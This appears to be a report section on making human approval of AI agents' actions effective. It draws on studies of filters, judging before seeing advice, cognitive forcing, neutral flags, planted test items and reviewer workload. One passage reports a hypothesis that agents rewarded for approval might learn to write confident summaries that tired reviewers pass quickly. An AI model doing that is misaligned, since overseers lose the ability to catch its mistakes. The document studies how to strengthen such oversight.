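At Leuven's hospital, pharmacists check prescriptions after doctors have written them. Every day except Sunday, software screens for potentially inappropriate prescriptions, and trained pharmacists review the ones it finds. If needed, they put a recommendation to the doctor in the patient's record, and they also phone if the risk could be severe. Doctors can keep working in the meantime, and the pharmacist is not reviewing the prescription while in the middle of writing it. Some patients may have received a first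 dose by then, in which case the check can only prevent further doses.

Undo only works if somebody notices the mistake while it can still be reversed. Suppose a company's staff notice 50% of wrongly deleted files within a day and 90% within a week. Keeping deleted files for a week instead of a day would let the company recover another 40% of the wrongly deleted ones, without asking anyone to approve deletions. The kept files have to be stored where the agent can't delete them.

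Many actions can't be undone. A company can't recall a leaked password, though it can change it before someone uses it. A military can't reverse a strike, but it can often postpone one on a building. For such actions, a delay window is useful only if someone with the authority to stop the action is watching.

### What the filter lets through

The main objection to all these designs is that a filter moves the risk to the requests it wrongly lets through, which reviewers never get a chance to refuse. When reviewers carefully examine 20 requests out of 500, managers may also place unwarranted confidence in the 480 that no one reviewed.

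In the Shanghai records, for example, the software flagged between two and four prescriptions a month for a wrong dose of mometasone, a nasal spray, from January to March 2024. In April, pharmacists revised the dosage rule for children aged 3 to 11, and in May the software flagged 3,022. If the new rule was right, the old one had probably been letting through thousands of wrong doses.

The new rule might have been too strict, but doctors seem to have mostly accepted it. Over the year, about 85% of the prescriptions flagged for this problem were stopped. Before April, even a perfect pharmacist reviewing the queue would have seen hardly any of them.

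A filter also changes the mix of requests the reviewer sees. In the example above, the share of dangerous requests in the queue rises from 1% to 20%, which should help, since people are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. But if the software blocks the obvious dangers itself, the reviewer gets only the ambiguous cases. A reviewer who sees only these may also forget what ordinary requests look like, which would make an unusual one harder to recognise.

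Random checks of actions that nobody reviewed address both problems. They give the reviewer some ordinary cases and can reveal mistakes nobody thought to look for. But they take a lot of time. Suppose the filter lets 480 requests through each day, one of them dangerous. Checking 20 at random for six minutes each would double the reviewer's workload by adding two hours, with only a one in 24 chance of including the dangerous request.

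After 25 days, the reviewer would have spent 50 hours checking 500 requests. If none were dangerous, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.6%, or almost three dangerous requests a day. The company could save time by concentrating on requests the filter almost escalated, or by planting known dangerous ones to see whether the filter stops them. Neither method is as good at finding types of mistake nobody expected.

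Measuring a miss rate reliably can take a lot of work, as breast screening shows. In the large Swedish trial described earlier, AI sent low-risk and intermediate-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* puts the share sent to one radiologist at about 90%. The researchers counted interval cancers, which are cancers that a screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one.

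Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 with standard reading by two radiologists. The difference could be due to chance, since the results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Even an 18% increase would be within the 20% limit the researchers had set in advance. The AI also helped radiologists spot cancers, so the trial didn't measure the effect of the sorting alone. Every image still had at least one human reader, unlike the actions that a coding agent's filter lets through.

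Another design sends a person some of the cases that human readers have already cleared. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which AI scored mammograms independently of two radiologists. If the score was high enough, the image went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had selected it. This did better than conventional reading. It takes less attention than reviewing a random sample because the AI picks out suspicious cases, but it can't reveal cancers that the radiologists and the AI both miss.

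The Swedish trial enrolled its last patient in December 2022, and its interval cancer results appeared in January 2026. If a software company waited three years to measure its filter's miss rate, it would probably have replaced the filter by then. It also couldn't count on learning of every mistake, because it may never discover a leaked file, whereas a missed cancer usually causes symptoms eventually.

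## Designs that change how the reviewer decides

A filter can give the reviewer fewer requests and more time for each, but the reviewer may still simply agree with the software. Other designs are meant to change how the reviewer decides. Researchers have tested some of these designs in experiments, while others are still proposals.

### Judging before seeing the advice

One design asks reviewers for their own verdict before showing them the AI's. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested this with 150 people in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. Participants read three criminal cases with witness statements that pointed to guilt or innocence. A supposed AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low, correctly in the first two cases and wrongly in the third. About half the participants had to confirm or change the AI's rating and then give their own verdict.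 The others gave their own verdict first.

In the third case, where the AI's rating was wrong, 66% of the people who had not yet seen it gave the right verdict, compared with 37% of those who had. The people who judged first then saw the rating and had to confirm or change it. Only 43% of them gave the right answer at that step, compared with 34% of the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. At least 17 of the 49 people who had been right gave up their correct verdict.

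Most people who went wrong at that step chose "medium", an option the AI never used:

| Answer after seeing the wrong rating | Judged first (74 people) | Saw the AI's rating first (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdict | 32 | 26 |
| Medium probability of guilt | 32 | 35 |
| Same as the AI | 10 | 15 |

Some participants chose "medium", an option that a reviewer who can only approve or refuse doesn't have. If all of them would have refused the AI's rating, the catch rates would be 86% for people who judged first and 80% for the rest. If they would all have approved it, the rates would be 43% and 34%. People who judged first do slightly better in both cases, but the experiment was too small to confirm such a modest benefit.

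A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, gave similar results. People's verdicts were closer to the evidence when they gave them before seeing the ratings, but seeing wrong ratings removed this advantage. Only 31% of those who judged first, and 30% of the others, then answered all three misleading cases correctly.

The organisation has to keep the reviewer's first verdict and act on it. Asking for an early verdict isn't enough if the reviewer can quietly replace it later. Agudo and colleagues suggest that a third party, such as an auditor or a committee, should settle disagreements between the reviewer and the AI. That would limit the extra work to those cases.

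Someone reviewing a coding agent has to see a command to judge it, but they could decide before seeing the agent's explanation or a risk score. An insurance doctor could read the patient's file before seeing the recommended denial. Reading the file first would take as long as a proper review, so an insurer that bought the software to avoid such reviews would save little time.

### Making people think before they accept

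Judging first is one kind of cognitive forcing, which means adding a step that makes people think before they can accept an answer. Medicine and aviation used such steps before AI, including checklists and pauses to reconsider a diagnosis. These steps don't always work. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019) tested one with doctors in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*. PSNet (2019), an American patient-safety website, reports that the doctors thought the tool helped, but it did not improve their diagnoses.

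*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports the best-known experiment with AI advice. The researchers showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others faced one of three forcing steps: they had to choose an answer first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it.

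| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion and explanation | Suggestion with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong. But people still followed almost half of its mistakes and did worse on those meals than people with no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that the forcing steps also made people reject some good advice. The three steps did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show which is best.

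Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and they caught the AI's mistakes best with the designs they liked and trusted least. This fits an analysis of more than 100 studies that found people generally prefer to avoid mental effort, described in *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* in Communications of the ACM. A company that chose its approval screen by user satisfaction could therefore pick the one on which reviewers catch the fewest errors. Buçinca and colleagues suggest saving the strongest forcing steps for the small share of decisions where they are likely to help.

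Later results are mixed. In a 2025 experiment by de Jong and colleagues, people relied less on wrong advice when they got only part of the explanation and had to work out the rest. But Vejandla and colleagues reported in 2026 that cognitive forcing did not protect decisions about mental health emergencies from biased AI advice.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested forcing questions on a task closer to an agent's work. The 214 participants reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. The researchers had put an error into three of the plans. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan's steps, another had to consider what would happen if an important step changed, a third did both exercises, and a fourth did neither.

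The group that looked for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed plans, but the difference was significant only in comparison with the group that answered what-if questions, not with the group that had no exercise. A further analysis that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks linked the assumptions exercise to less accurate feedback than no exercise. The abstract's statement that this exercise "most effectively reduced overreliance" is therefore more encouraging than the results.

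*AI Watchdog* (2026) found that a simple warning worked better than one that required a written reply. In its experiment, 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that pushed them towards certain choices, such as a more expensive hotel. People followed 72% of this steering without a warning and 54% when a separate monitor warned them as it happened. When they also had to write a reply to the warning, the result did not differ significantly from no warning. Each group had only 30 people and nobody spent real money, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, but the results give no reason to assume that a more demanding step will catch more steering.

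### Explanations and neutral flags

Explanations alone don't reliably help, as the 8% in the meal experiment shows. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) offer a reason in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Across five studies with 731 people, explanations helped when using them to check the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task. If an explanation is hard to check, people have little reason to use it.

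Microsoft (2024) reviewed about 50 papers and reached a compatible conclusion, that explanations designed for verification reduced overreliance. Other explanations can backfire. *Who Does What?*, a review of how people use language models in decisions, cites a finding that explanations led users to overestimate the model's accuracy. Pham, Illingworth-Vera and Thomas (2026), in *AI interventions as hypothesis cues*, also describe mixed results, in which some remedies made overreliance worse.

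For an approval prompt, this means giving the reviewer a fact they can check, preferably from a source other than the agent. "I am removing unneeded temporary files" is the agent's explanation. "This command deletes 214 files, and three have no backup" could come from the operating system and the backup service, and it takes a few seconds to read.

Prompts can also leave out the recommendation. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* describes an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to a mental health crisis. Their decisions were unbiased without AI. When a biased system recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When a similarly biased system only flagged a feature of the case, their decisions stayed unbiased.

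Neutral flags add almost no time to a review. However, reviewers who aren't swayed by a wrong flag may also ignore a correct one, so an organisation would need to test whether they still respond to correct flags.

### Fictional threats at the airport

Airports check whether screeners are still paying attention by sometimes adding a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. This is called threat image projection. The software records whether the screener spots the fake threat and gives feedback, which screeners rarely get otherwise because real threats are uncommon.

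The result is a catch rate for each screener. Under European Union rules, screeners at many airports whose rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they can resume screening, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). At the airport in that study, screeners caught 88% of the fictional threats.

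Some of the fakes were easy to recognise as fakes. Based on 51 professional screeners' ratings of 600 of the images, an estimated 34% of the airport's fictional threats looked flawed or showed an unrealistic situation. For example, an object might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. The share was 65% for threats the software placed among loose items in a tray and 8% for those it placed in a bag.

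The 88% figure may therefore overstate how well screeners catch real threats. But even if screeners caught every unrealistic fake, they must still have caught about 82% of the others.

Riz à Porta and colleagues argue that the fakes also improve detection, because people are better at finding things they see more often, and because feedback can motivate them. Their study did not test this. Testing it would require comparing screeners who see the fakes with screeners who don't, using the same hidden test objects for both groups.

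### Planting dangerous requests

The same method could work for approvals of AI actions. Suppose a reviewer gets 500 requests a day, five of them dangerous, and the company adds 50 planted dangerous ones. Dangerous requests would then make up 10% of the queue instead of 1%. If the reviewer missed them at the rates in Wolfe's search experiments (30% when targets are 1% of items, 16% when they are 10%), the reviewer would catch about 4.2 of the five real dangers on average, up from 3.5. The company could also check each day how many of the 50 planted requests the reviewer caught.

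As in Anthropic's trial, a planted command must not run even if the reviewer approves it, so a company using such commands in live work would need a reliable way to block them. A failed block could be catastrophic in military use, so armed forces might plant false entries only in exercises, or early on, while analysts are still proposing targets.

Convincing fakes are also harder to make for software than for luggage. A fictional gun can go into almost any suitcase, but a fictional command has to fit the project, because a developer who sees a command to delete a database the project doesn't have will recognise it as a test. Commands based on the company's own past mistakes would be more convincing, but they would measure only how well reviewers catch the kinds of mistake the company already knows about.

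The catch rate also means little unless the company counts how many harmless requests reviewers refuse. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that planted tests are a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to evaluate performance. They add that the tests are subject to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it.

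### What builders and employers owe the reviewer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that users now have almost all the responsibility for making oversight work, and that companies tell them to double-check an agent's output without giving them the means to do it. Like Bainbridge, they think people lose skill by relying on automation, so "oversight degrades the overseer." They want builders to design prompts that support careful judgement, and employers to protect reviewers' attention with breaks, shifts and rotation.

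They also describe how careless approval could affect the AI itself. If a company trains its agents to treat approval as success, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that tired reviewers approve quickly, making mistakes even harder to notice. This is a hypothesis, and their paper does not show that it has happened.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, just as people learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent asks the person to authorise actions during a plan that is already under way. This difference could make adapting harder, but only studies that follow reviewers over time can show whether people adapt anyway.

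They propose these remedies without reporting trials, but older research supports some of them. In a 1996 flight-simulation experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, people watched an automatic system while doing other tasks. Some took over the automated task for ten minutes, then handed it back, and afterwards detected more of the automation's failures than people who had only watched. This supports moving reviewers between assisted and unassisted work, but the sessions were too short to show whether switching preserves skill over months.

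The evidence on adding a second person is less encouraging. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues reported in 2000 that two-person crews in a simulated cockpit were as likely as people working alone to follow wrong automated instructions and to miss events the automation had not reported. Training about automation bias reduced how often people followed wrong instructions, but not how often they missed unreported events. The crew members worked together, so the experiment did not test two people who decide separately.

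Separate reviewers can fail on the same cases. Suppose each catches half of all dangerous requests. If their misses were unrelated, together they would catch 75%. But if half the dangerous requests are obvious, and each reviewer catches 90% of those and 10% of the rest, together they catch only 59%. A second reviewer with different information, such as a recent satellite image or the patient's full file, may help more than someone who reads the same screen as the first.

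US federal rules limit the workload of people who screen for cervical cancer. A person who examines smears by hand may look at no more than 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours, which allows just under five minutes per slide. Laboratories must also have someone re-examine at least 10% of the smears first judged normal. Congress tightened the law in 1988 after reports that overworked staff were missing cancers. The rule shows that a government can limit the pace of review in a commercial business, but not whether this particular limit helps people catch more cancers.

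### Which remedies survive pressure for speed

The pressure for speed that weakened the approval step can also undermine all these remedies. The table shows the estimated time they would add to a reviewer's two hours a day. It uses the earlier example, in which a filter reduces 500 requests, reviewed for about 14 seconds each, to 20, reviewed for six minutes each.

| Remedy | Added time, 500 requests | Added time, 20 requests |
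|---|---|---|
| Neutral fact in the prompt, three seconds to read | 25 minutes | 1 minute |
| One planted request for every ten real ones | 12 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 30-second wait before each decision | 4 hours 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Second reviewer at the same pace | 2 hours | 2 hours |

The 30-second wait is practical only with the filter, because without it the reviewer's two hours would become more than six and the company would probably remove the wait within days. Reviewers could also get around the wait by opening several requests at once or answering email until the button appeared.

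Forcing steps are especially easy to cut because managers can see, for example, that a question adds 20 seconds to each approval, but usually have no way to count the mistakes it prevents. Rotation and breaks have the same weakness, since they appear in the schedule as lost hours.

Planted tests are better protected because they measure how often reviewers catch errors. If the catch rate falls from 70% to 30% after a manager shortens the reviews, the loss is as visible as the time saved. Judging first can also provide a measure if the early verdicts are recorded, because an auditor can count how often reviewers were right at first but changed their minds to agree with the software.

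A performance measure protects the remedy only if somebody has to act on it. Cigna counted how many claims its doctors cleared, which rewarded speed. An airport screener with a low score must stop screening until they pass a test, so the employer loses working hours. But this puts most of the burden on the screener, even though a long queue and an impatient supervisor may have caused the low score.

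Managers can also make the number meaningless by planting obvious errors. People whose output targets depend on fast approval should therefore not write the tests.

Comparing catch rates at different workloads would show whether the reviewer or the pace is at fault. Suppose one request in 100 is dangerous, and planted tests show that reviewers catch 70% of dangerous requests at 20 requests an hour but only 30% at 60 an hour. In 100 hours, a reviewer at the slower pace would handle 2,000 requests and let six dangerous ones through. At the faster pace, the same reviewer would handle 6,000 and let 42 through. Whoever set the faster pace would then have to justify letting through seven times as many dangerous requests to get three times the output.
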